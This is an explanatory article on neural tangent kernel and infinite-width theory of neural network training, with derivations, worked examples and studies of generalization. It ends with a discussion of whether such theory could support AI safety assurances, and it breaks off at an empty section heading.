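# The neural tangent kernel, infinite-width theory and the hope of making neural network training safe to reason about

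## Background on training, width and learned features

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that describes how a training step on one example changes a neural network's output on another. This function changes during training in an ordinary network, but it stays fixed in a network with infinitely wide layers that is set up in a certain way, so the training can be solved exactly. Mathematicians worked this out between 2018 and 2020, alongside a rival account of infinite width, the mean-field limit, in which the inner parts of the network do change. Some people concerned with AI safety hoped such theory would show what a network learns and so help them judge whether to trust it. Whether it can is still disputed.

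### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The usual notation is $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers, the parameters. The simplest design, the fully connected network, passes the input through a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With a single hidden layer and a single output, the whole network is

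$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h\,\sigma(w_h\cdot x+b_h).$$

Here $H$, the number of neurons in the hidden layer, is the *width*, and the number of layers is the *depth*. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) lists counterparts of width in other designs, including the number of channels (parallel filters) in the convolutional networks used on images. In a network with a residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, the width is the length of that vector.

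Training needs a set of examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from the right answer, such as the squared difference. The average loss over the training examples is the training error $L(\theta)$. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this error fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

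where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Theorists often let the steps become infinitely small. The sequence of jumps then turns into a smooth path that obeys the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$, and this idealization is *gradient flow*. Nobody trains a real network that way, but a differential equation is much easier to handle than a long chain of jumps.

Users care about a network's error on new examples, but gradient descent uses only the training data. A large network usually has far more parameters than training examples, so many settings of $\theta$ fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs. Favero (2025) notes in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that the same networks that do well on real images have enough capacity to memorize completely random labels. Something other than the data must therefore favour the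 fits that have low error on new examples. This is called *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### Features, chosen and learned

A hidden *feature* is a property of the input to which a hidden neuron, or a group of them, responds. In a network trained on photographs, one neuron may become active when a curve at a certain angle crosses a certain part of the image. In a language model, one may respond to a plural subject whose verb has yet to appear. These detectors form during training without anyone designing them. The weights start out random, so each neuron at first responds to an arbitrary mix of its inputs. Later layers tend to respond to more complex features than earlier ones. Favero compares this ordering to the visual cortex of primates, but adds that nobody can yet quantify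 how it affects performance.

Older statistical methods do without any of this. In linear regression on fixed features, a person decides beforehand which properties of the input matter, writes them as functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, and fits only the weight that each should get:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\phi_k(x).$$

A linear model that predicts house prices, for instance, might use floor area, age and distance from a station as features. With the squared loss, the training error is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and linear algebra can find one directly.

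Kernel regression arrives at the same kind of predictor from another side. A *kernel* $K(x,x')$ is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a sum over the training examples $x_1,\dots,x_P$, each counted according to its similarity:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}\alpha_\nu\,K(x_\nu,x),\qquad \alpha=(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the scores for every pair of training inputs, $y$ holds their labels, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a constant, often small, that limits overfitting to noise. If the kernel has the form $K(x,x')=\sum_k\phi_k(x)\phi_k(x')$, this is linear regression on the features $\phi_k$ with a corresponding penalty on large weights. The list of features can be infinite because they never have to be computed individually.

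In both methods, the measure of similarity is fixed before training begins. The data determine the coefficients but don't change the similarity scores. A kernel that compares photographs pixel by pixel will give a low score to a cat and the same cat moved ten pixels to the left, even after training on a million photographs of cats. A network that has learned to detect cats has in effect changed its measure of similarity. This difference between fixed and learned features is central to the dispute over the NTK.

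### Why anyone would study an infinite network

The weights of one layer in a neural network multiply the outputs of the layer below, so the effect of changing any weight depends on the values of many others. As a function of all the weights, the training error has valleys, plateaus and passes rather than the shape of a single bowl, and no formula gives its minimum. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that the equations of training are explicit and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. They attribute the difficulty to the hundreds of billions of interacting parameters in current systems, and a theory that followed each one seems all but hopeless to them.

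Physicists met the same difficulty with gases. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and nobody computes their paths. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature without describing individual molecules. Physicists derive it for infinitely many particles, yet it accurately describes real gases, which have finitely many. Neural network theorists hope for a similar simplification from width. If a layer has enough neurons, the details of any one neuron should stop mattering, and a few summary quantities should be enough to describe the layer.

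Taking the infinite-width limit requires specifying how the initial weights, the layer outputs and the learning rate change as the width grows. A rule that specifies this is called a *parameterization*. Simon and colleagues explain that the rate at which the initial weights shrink with width determines which of two quite different limits appears, the kernel limit or the mean-field limit.

### Random networks and Gaussian processes

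The first result about infinite width predates the NTK by more than two decades and concerns untrained networks. Neal (1994) approached the subject from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution over possible answers, called the prior, and revises it using data. For a neural network, the natural prior is a distribution over weights. Weights are hard to interpret directly, so Neal asked what distribution over *functions* this prior implies, especially when the hidden layer becomes very large.

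Suppose the input $x$ to the one-layer network above is fixed and every weight is drawn independently at random, with the output weights $a_h$ having mean zero and variance one. The output is then a sum of $H$ independent random terms, all with the same distribution, divided by $\sqrt{H}$. By the central limit theorem, the output approaches a normal (Gaussian) distribution as $H$ grows, provided the terms have bounded variance. The divisor has to be $\sqrt{H}$ because the spread of the outputs would grow without limit if there were no divisor, while dividing by $H$ would shrink the output to zero, which is its value at the start of training in the mean-field limit.

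Now take a second input $x'$. The same random neurons produce both outputs, so the two are correlated, and more strongly so if the neurons respond to both inputs alike. The theorem also covers this case, as well as any finite number of inputs at once. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution is a *Gaussian process*. Its mean and its covariance function specify it completely, and since the mean here is zero, everything sits in the covariance:

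$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{w,b}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,\sigma(w\cdot x'+b)\big].$$

This is the product of one neuron's responses to the two inputs, averaged over random weights. It is a kernel in the sense defined above, and it depends on the design of the network and the distribution of the weights, not on any training data. Neal found that the random functions can be smooth or as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion, depending on the nonlinearity and the distribution of the input weights. He also showed that weights with suitably heavy-tailed distributions lead to non-Gaussian limits.

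Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived the covariance explicitly for two common kinds of neuron and remarked that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one, because updating a Gaussian process on data takes only linear algebra. The mean prediction is exactly the kernel regression formula given earlier, with $\lambda$ as the noise variance, and the same calculation gives a measure of uncertainty for each prediction.

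Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended the argument to deeper networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* by applying it layer by layer. If the outputs of one layer are independent Gaussian processes, the next layer again sums many independent terms, and a fixed formula gives its covariance from that of the layer below. Their main derivation takes the layers to infinite width one at a time, starting with the first. In real networks all the layers are finite, so the inputs to the second layer are only approximately Gaussian, and the errors might in principle accumulate on the way to the output. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) ruled this out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* with a proof in which all the layers grow at the same time, possibly at different rates. The proof requires independent normal weights with suitably scaled variances, and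 a nonlinearity that grows no faster than linearly, as is true of the ReLU and nearly every other nonlinearity in common use.

Some experiments give evidence about how wide a network must be before the infinite-width theory applies. Matthews and colleagues compared finite Bayesian networks with the matching Gaussian processes on six datasets and found close agreement on five, although the sampling method needed so much computation that both the networks and the datasets had to be small. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks by gradient methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. As the networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process, whose best version often did better than the trained networks. The comparison somewhat favours the Gaussian process, however, because the networks were fully connected, and practitioners normally use other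 kinds for photographs.

Neal himself called the limit "disappointing" because "infinite networks do not have hidden units that represent 'hidden features'". Pleiss and Cunningham quote him in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* and make his objection precise. The average prediction of a finite-width Bayesian network is a mixture over many kernels, and the training data influence how much each kernel contributes. As the width grows, the mixture collapses onto a single kernel that does not depend on the data. They illustrate this with deep Gaussian processes, which generalize neural networks by making each layer a Gaussian process. On noisy data with a sudden step in the middle, a model of width one fitted the step, but the infinitely wide version could not. They also report that ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights became worse beyond a certain width,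 around 500 neurons per layer on a standard image dataset, but they caution that this may not hold for networks trained without the penalty.

### What people want from a theory of training

Neither random networks nor Bayesian updating is a close model of gradient descent, which produces the systems in use. A theory of gradient descent could serve several purposes, and a result that helps with one may be useless for another.

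The least ambitious goal is a *convergence guarantee*, a proof that gradient descent from a random start will bring the training error close to zero without getting stuck. Such convergence is far from obvious when the loss is not bowl-shaped. But the guarantee covers only the training examples, so a network that has memorized random labels also satisfies it.

Most theorists also want an *average-error prediction*, which gives the expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. Classical learning theory gave an upper bound on the error on new data, equal to the training error plus a term that grows with the model's capacity and shrinks with the number of examples. For a network able to memorize random labels, that term is so large that the bound is almost uninformative. Simon and colleagues describe a newer body of work that aims for accurate predictions of typical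 behaviour rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. These calculations often also average over the random choice of training set and initial weights, so they describe a typical training run, whereas a company deploys the network from a single run.

Safety often calls for a *model-specific assurance* that a particular trained network will not behave in some stated bad way on any input from a stated set. If $S$ is the set of inputs, $B$ the set of unacceptable outputs and $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters, the claim is that $f(x;\hat\theta)\notin B$ for every $x$ in $S$. One small example is a *certificate*, a proof that a given model's prediction cannot change under any alteration of a stated kind and size, such as changing each pixel of a photograph by at most a set amount.

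A low average error does not provide such an assurance. A model that fails dangerously on one input in a million and is right on all the others has a very low average error, and a test on ten thousand random examples has about a 99 per cent chance of finding no failure. Yet a person who searches for the bad input may find it and use it as often as they like. The set $S$ may also include inputs that never occur in the source of the training data, and the average error over that source does not measure performance on them. Nor does safety in this sense imply a low average error, since a model that returns the same harmless sentence to every request is safe but useless. $B$ can also be hard to write down. It takes one line for a classifier that must not mistake a stop sign for a speed limit, but nobody has a comparable formula for a language model that must not deceive its user.

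## The kernel view of very wide networks

By 2020 one could seriously argue that theorists had solved the training of sufficiently wide neural networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had shown that gradient descent on an infinitely wide network follows an equation that can be solved with linear algebra. The solution gives the network's output on every input at every moment of training, without running the training. A proof that the training error goes to zero follows almost at once, and other theorists soon derived formulas for the average error on new examples. The result is now taught in lectures such as Halverson's *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tells string theorists that the average final prediction of infinitely many trained networks is exactly solvable in one supervised setting. Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 argument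 for a theory of deep learning, list kernel regression among the field's solvable cases, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom.

### From a change in the weights to a change in the output

Gradient descent acts on the weights, but what matters to a user is the output. The chain rule connects the two. Take training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_P$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_P$ and a network with a single output, and let the training error be half the sum of the squared differences, $L=\tfrac12\sum_\nu (f(x_\nu;\theta)-y_\nu)^2$. This differs from the average squared error only by a constant factor, which changes the speed of training and nothing else. Under gradient flow the parameters move according to

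$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}\big(f(x_\nu;\theta)-y_\nu\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_\nu;\theta).$$

Each training example pushes the parameters along the gradient of its own output, in proportion to its own remaining error. As the parameters move, the output on any input $x$ moves too, at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first equation into this rate gives

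$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}K_t(x,x_\nu)\big(f(x_\nu)-y_\nu\big),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel. For each parameter, it multiplies the sensitivity of the output on $x$ by the sensitivity of the output on $x'$, then sums these products over all parameters. If the same parameters push both outputs in the same direction, $K_t(x,x')$ is large and positive, and a step that raises the output on $x'$ also raises it on $x$. If the two outputs depend on different parameters, $K_t(x,x')$ is near zero, and training on one input hardly affects the output on the other.

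The equation is exact for a network of any width, but it is of little use by itself. The kernel depends on gradients that change with the weights, so computing it throughout training requires tracking all the weights. Jacot and colleagues showed that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training.

### Why the kernel becomes fixed

For the network with one hidden layer described in the previous section, one can write the kernel out in full. Let $z_h=w_h\cdot x+b_h$ be the input to neuron $h$ before the nonlinearity, and $z'_h$ the same quantity for $x'$. Then

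$$K(x,x')=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\sigma(z_h)\,\sigma(z'_h)+a_h^2\,\sigma'(z_h)\,\sigma'(z'_h)\,(x\cdot x'+1)\Big].$$

The first product comes from the output weights, and the second from the input weights and the constants. At the start of training, the kernel is an average over $H$ neurons with independent random weights, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as $H$ grows. Wide networks with different random starting weights therefore have nearly the same kernel. The first part of the limit is the covariance that Neal had found for random networks, while the second part is new and comes from training the hidden layer.

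The first theorem of Jacot and colleagues establishes this for any depth. The limiting kernel follows from a recursion over the layers,

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=K^{(\ell)}(x,x')\,\dot C^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')+C^{(\ell+1)}(x,x'),$$

where $C^{(\ell+1)}$ is the Gaussian-process covariance of a random network with $\ell+1$ layers of weights, and $\dot C^{(\ell+1)}$ is the average product of the slopes $\sigma'$ at the two inputs. The last term represents learning in the top layer and the product represents learning in all the layers beneath it. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, so anyone can compute it before seeing any data.

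According to the second theorem, the kernel then stays at this value throughout training, even though the network learns to fit its labels. Suppose the hidden layer has 10,000 neurons. The factor $1/\sqrt H$ multiplies each neuron's contribution to the output by 1/100. The same factor appears in the gradients, so over a given stretch of training each weight moves by an amount on the order of 1/100. One neuron therefore changes the output by roughly 1/10,000, but gradient descent moves all 10,000 neurons in directions that reduce the error, and the small changes add up to a change of order one. The kernel is an average over the neurons, so if every term changes by about 1/100, the average can't change by much more than that. With a million neurons the bound is about 1/1,000, and in the infinite-width limit the kernel doesn't change at all, although the output still reaches the labels. No single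 hidden neuron noticeably changes what it responds to, which critics soon held against the theory.

Both theorems apply to fully connected networks whose initial weights are independent standard normal numbers, with a factor of one over the square root of the width in every layer. This convention is now called the *NTK parameterization*. The proofs let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, starting with the first. The second theorem also requires a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU because of its kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues thought this condition only made the proof easier, and they used the ReLU in their own experiments. The training set must be finite and stay the same as the width grows, and the theorem covers training up to any fixed time but not indefinitely.

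Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel on inputs from a circle, using networks with four layers of weights trained from ten random starts at each of two widths. At width 500, the kernel varied visibly between starts and had grown after 200 training steps. At width 10,000, it varied less and stayed almost fixed. The kernel averaged over the random starts was very similar at both widths.

### A linear model in disguise

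Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, looked at the same limit from the side of the weights. If these barely move, the network should stay close to its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point $\theta_0$,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The kernel view treats training a very wide network as linear regression on fixed features. Each feature is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one parameter at initialization, and the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors is the NTK. The model is linear in its parameters but can be as nonlinear in its input as the network itself, so it can fit data that no straight line would fit.

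Their main theorem bounds the gap between the network and this linear model. For squared loss, hidden layers of equal width $H$ and inputs of bounded size, the gap stays of order $1/\sqrt H$ throughout training, however long it runs, with probability close to one. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the training data to be above zero, so that any pattern of labels can be learned. The learning rate must also stay below a threshold that depends on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The NTK parameterization is not essential, because the same behaviour appears in the standard one, where the initial weights themselves are small, if the learning rate is inversely proportional to the width.

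In experiments, the agreement was often better than the theorem guarantees. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, for about 131,000 steps at each width $H$. The theorem's bound on the change in the kernel is of order $1/\sqrt H$, but the measured change shrank almost as fast as $1/H$. They also trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels, a type of convolutional network used in practice, on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs, using random batches and momentum. Its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear model.

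Lee and colleagues used small learning rates in these experiments, and found that the gap between a network of fixed width and its linear model grows with the size of the dataset. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target, and a network that departs from its linear model early on can end up far from it. Lee and colleagues suspected that some layers of modern networks operate far from the linear regime. Later research examined how far networks trained in the ordinary way depart from their kernels.

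### Other architectures

Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for a design that few practitioners would choose for images or text. In *Tensor Programs II*, Yang (2020) proved that the kernel has a fixed limit at the start of training for any network built from standard components. These include convolutions, recurrent connections, batch normalization (which rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of a batch of examples) and attention, the central operation in the transformers behind current language models. Yang and Littwin (2021) then proved in *Tensor Programs IIb* that the kernel stays fixed during training for the same class of networks.

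Earlier proofs bounded how much the kernel moves for one architecture at a time. Yang instead writes the whole computation, including the backward pass that finds the gradients, as a program built from two operations, multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a vector. A general theorem then gives the distribution of the entries of every vector in the program as the width grows.

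The backward pass is difficult to analyze because it uses the transposes of the same random matrices as the forward pass. If a vector $u$ is multiplied first by $W^\top$ and then by $W$, entry $\alpha$ of the result is $u_\alpha$ plus noise, because the squares of the entries in each row of $W$ add up to about one. If the two matrices were independent, the result would be only noise. Theorists had often ignored this dependence between the matrices when they calculated gradients. Yang showed that they may do so at the start of training if the output weights are random with mean zero, independent of the other weights, and appear nowhere else in the network. He also gave an example where this condition fails and ignoring the dependence gives the wrong kernel. After the first training step, the dependence matters even when the condition holds, and much of Yang and Littwin's work consists of keeping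 track of it.

A transformer therefore has a limit in which its training is kernel regression, but the transformers in use may not be close to it. The proof assumes the NTK parameterization and holds depth, data and training time fixed as width goes to infinity, whereas a large language model has far more training examples than neurons in any layer.

### The solution

Once the kernel is constant, the rest is linear algebra. Let $f(t)$ be the list of outputs on the $P$ training inputs at time $t$, $y$ the list of labels and $\mathbf K$ the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The equation for the outputs becomes

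$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\mathbf K\,(f-y).$$

The gap $f-y$ shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, as in radioactive decay, except that a matrix replaces the decay constant. If the outputs start at zero, the solution is

$$f(t)=\big(I-e^{-\mathbf K t}\big)\,y,$$

where $e^{-\mathbf Kt}$ is the matrix exponential, defined by the same power series as the ordinary one. For a new input $x_*$, let $k(x_*,X)$ be the row of its kernel values with the training inputs. Its output changes at the rate $k(x_*,X)\,(y-f(t))$, and adding up these changes over time gives

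$$f(x_*,t)=k(x_*,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\mathbf Kt}\big)\,y\;\longrightarrow\;k(x_*,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}y .$$

The final prediction is exactly the kernel regression formula of the previous section, with the constant $\lambda$ set to zero.

A real network starts from a random function $f_0$ rather than from zero, which adds a term $f_0(x_*)-k(x_*,X)\mathbf K^{-1}f_0(X)$ to the final prediction. This term vanishes on the training inputs and averages to zero over random starts, so the formula gives the mean prediction of many trained networks and the extra term gives their spread. Subtracting the network's initial output from the network also removes the term. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each 8,192 neurons wide, and found that the predicted mean and spread both matched well throughout training. If only the output weights train, the final networks are draws from the Bayesian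 posterior of the Gaussian process that the earlier theory described. When all the layers train, the spread is still Gaussian, but it isn't Bayesian uncertainty, because the networks are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

The outputs converge to the labels if $\mathbf K$ has only positive eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does when the inputs are distinct and have equal length, the nonlinearity is not a polynomial, and the network has at least one hidden layer. This establishes convergence in the infinite-width limit under those conditions. Separate proofs for finite widths followed.

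### The order in which patterns are learned

The solution also shows what the network learns first. An eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ is a list of values on the training inputs, a pattern, that the matrix merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. Write $s_k$ for the eigenvalues and $u_k$ for the corresponding eigenvectors, and split the labels into these patterns, $y=\sum_k c_k u_k$. Then

$$f(t)=\sum_k\big(1-e^{-s_k t}\big)\,c_k\,u_k .$$

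Each pattern approaches its target independently of the others. After a time $1/s_k$ the network has learned about 63 per cent of it.

Suppose there are two training inputs and

$$\mathbf K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1. The first is what the two labels have in common, the second is the difference between them. Here $y=(1,1)+(1,-1)$, so the outputs are

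$$f(t)=(1-e^{-3t})\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+(1-e^{-t})\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $t=1$ the network has learned 95 per cent of the common part and 63 per cent of the difference, and the outputs are about 1.58 and 0.32. For a test point whose kernel value with each training input is 1.5, the network's final prediction is $1.5\times 4/3-1.5\times 2/3=1.0$, since $\mathbf K^{-1}y=(4/3,-2/3)$.

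| Time | Output on first input (label 2) | Output on second input (label 0) | Output on test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The second output is correct at the start and then gets worse. The two inputs are similar, so training on the first also raises the output on the second, which then falls back as training fits the slower pattern $(1,-1)$. The test point is equally similar to both training inputs, so its output depends only on the fast pattern. By $t=1$ it has almost reached its final value, while the training outputs are still some distance from theirs.

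Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the network fits its data completely. If the patterns with large eigenvalues carry the signal and those with small eigenvalues carry mostly noise, stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. In the example, stopping early would be right if both labels should have been 1 and the difference were a measurement error, but wrong if the difference were real. The kernel does not show which is the case.

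The gaps between eigenvalues can be large. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest corresponds to a nearly constant function, so the network learns the overall level of the labels about forty times faster than anything else. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue determines how long training takes to fit everything.

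### The average error on new examples

The eigenvectors above belong to one training set. To predict the error on new data, theorists use the corresponding functions for the whole source of inputs. An eigenfunction $\phi_k$ with eigenvalue $\mu_k$ satisfies $\mathbb E_{x'}[K(x,x')\,\phi_k(x')]=\mu_k\phi_k(x)$, where the average runs over inputs from that source. Any target function can be written as a sum $\sum_k v_k\phi_k$. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average test error from the eigenvalues $\mu_k$, the coefficients $v_k$, the noise in the labels and the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, arrived at an equivalent formula by a shorter route and put it in a form that is easier to read. They assign each eigenfunction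 a *learnability*

$$\mathcal L_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\kappa},\qquad\text{where }\kappa\text{ solves}\qquad \sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\kappa}+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}=P .$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as a threshold that falls as examples are added. An eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is far above it has learnability near one, which means that the model has learned it; one far below has learnability near zero. With noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ in the labels, training and test alike, the average squared error on new examples is

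$$\mathcal E=\underbrace{\frac{P}{P-\sum_k\mathcal L_k^2}}_{\text{multiplier}}\Big(\sum_k(1-\mathcal L_k)^2v_k^2+\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

The sum in brackets measures how much of the target the model has yet to learn, and the multiplier measures how much the model overfits.

When $\lambda=0$, the learnabilities add up to exactly $P$, the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law. Each example adds one unit to the total, and the kernel only determines how that total is divided among the eigenfunctions. Raising one eigenvalue helps the model learn that eigenfunction and can only hurt its learning of the others, so no kernel is good at everything. A kernel does well on a task if it has large eigenvalues where the target has large coefficients, which Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment. They used the NTK of a two-layer network to tell handwritten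 zeros from ones, and eights from nines. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the top eigenfunctions accounted for more of the labels for zeros and ones, and the error on that task fell faster, as the formula predicted.

For a fully connected network and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the kernel's top eigenfunctions are low-degree polynomials. Learning the degree-$k$ part of a target takes on the order of $D^k$ examples in $D$ dimensions, so the network learns linear trends first, then quadratic ones. This makes precise the idea that networks are biased toward simple functions, at least in the kernel limit.

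The law also predicts a clear failure on the parity function, which takes $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and depends on whether the number of positive inputs is odd or even. For the NTK of any fully connected network and odd $d$, parity has the lowest learnability in a group of $2^{d-1}$ eigenfunctions, so its share of the $P$ units is at most $P/2^{d-1}$. With 31 inputs, getting the squared error down to 0.25 would take more than 500 million examples, while a model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

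The derivations are less secure than the theorems about the kernel itself. Canatar and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a general proof, and their formula strictly describes a limit with infinitely many examples. Simon and colleagues proved the conservation law exactly for any finite training set, but their derivation of the error formula, which they call nonrigorous, assumes that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables. Experiments support the formula well. Simon and colleagues found that it matched networks with four hidden layers of width 500 on artificial tasks and on pairs of image classes, and in one experiment it still worked at widths as low as 20. In a test by Canatar and colleagues with 50,000 hidden neurons, the formula stopped matching the network once the training set became very large, because the finite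 width began to matter.

### Why more data can make the error worse

In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to *double descent*, in which a model's test error first falls as the model gets bigger, then rises to a peak and falls again. Classical statistics had led people to expect only the first fall and the rise. The kernel formulas predict a closely related effect as the number of training examples grows, rather than the size of the model.

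Suppose a kernel has only 100 eigenfunctions, all with the same eigenvalue, and $\lambda=0$. With 50 examples, each eigenfunction has learnability 1/2, and the multiplier in the error formula is $50/(50-25)=2$. With 99 examples, each learnability is 0.99, and the multiplier is $99/(99-98.01)=100$, so any label noise is multiplied by 100 in the error. With 200 examples, the model has learned all 100 eigenfunctions, and the multiplier is back to 2. Near 100 examples, the model has just enough freedom to fit every noisy label exactly, which makes its predictions elsewhere vary wildly. With more examples, it has to average over the noise.

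Canatar and colleagues showed that noise alone causes the peak in this model. With clean labels the error falls steadily to zero, and with noisy ones a suitable $\lambda$ removes the peak. In more realistic kernels, parts of the target that are still too complex to learn also act like noise, so a learning curve can have several peaks. The eigenvalues of deep ReLU networks fall off more slowly than those of shallow ones, which works like a larger $\lambda$ and dampens the peaks.

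Simon and colleagues found another way that adding data can increase error, unrelated to double descent. If the target is an eigenfunction with a small enough eigenvalue, training on a few examples gives a higher error than training on none, because the model fits those examples with a function that is easier to learn.

Simon and colleagues also used the formula to explain the *deep bootstrap*, an observation about ordinary networks by Nakkiran and colleagues (2020). After the same number of training steps, a network with more data does hardly better than one with less, unless the smaller dataset is so small that the network has already fitted it completely. In the kernel picture, training time limits what the model learns at first, and the amount of data limits it only later. Simon and colleagues plotted error curves for kernel regression on handwritten digits beside those of an 18-layer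 convolutional network on photographs, and the two sets of curves have the same shape. Because the models and data differ, this supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it quantitatively.

The formula for the error is called the "omniscient risk estimator" because using it requires knowing the distribution of the inputs and the coefficients of the target function, which is the function the network is supposed to learn. In the experiments, the researchers estimated both from a large set of labelled images. The formula can therefore help explain why one task needs more data than another, but a user who lacks the right answers can't use it to check whether a model has found them. Simon and colleagues nonetheless saw a possible use in AI safety. One could construct a small problem with a desired function and a simpler but undesirable alternative, then calculate which of the two a kernel model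 learns.

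## The hope that solvable training would help make AI safe

The kernel formulas also apply to inputs unlike anything in a network's training data, and it is easy to see why this appealed to people worried about the safety of AI. None of them seems to have written out the whole argument, but the things that several of them did write fit together roughly as follows:

1. The training of a neural network has a solvable mathematical description.
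2. The solution says which function the network will learn.
3. People can check that function for unsafe behaviour, including on inputs outside the training data.
4. So people can have assurance about a network before they deploy it.

Theorists held the claim about solvable training very firmly because Jacot and colleagues, and later Yang and Littwin, had proved it for infinite width. But deployable networks have finite width, so the safety argument also depends on their behaving like the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues found experimental support for this, but they also cited a warning from Chizat and colleagues, made soon after the theory appeared, that infinitely wide networks may be too simple to resemble realistic ones.

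Researchers also supported the claim that the solution shows which function a network learns, though in more cautious words. Jacot and colleagues called their kernel "central to describe the generalization features" of neural networks, meaning how they behave on new inputs. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced software for computing with infinite networks, presented these networks as useful theoretical tools for understanding a wide range of phenomena in deep learning. Strictly speaking, the solution gives a distribution over functions, because the random starting weights still affect the final outputs.

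Hardly anyone asserted outright that people could check the learned function for unsafe behaviour. In one sense they trivially can, since the formula gives the output for any input, but anyone who has the trained network can get that output by running it. A theory would have to add something that testing can't, such as a statement about a whole class of inputs, or a reason why training favours one of two behaviours that fit the data equally well. The 2021 eigenlearning paper had suggested studying the second of these in a small artificial problem.

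Nobody seems to have promised in print that infinite-width theory would deliver safety guarantees. The hope was mostly implicit, and those who came closest to stating it expected the benefit to come in the long run.

### A review from December 2019

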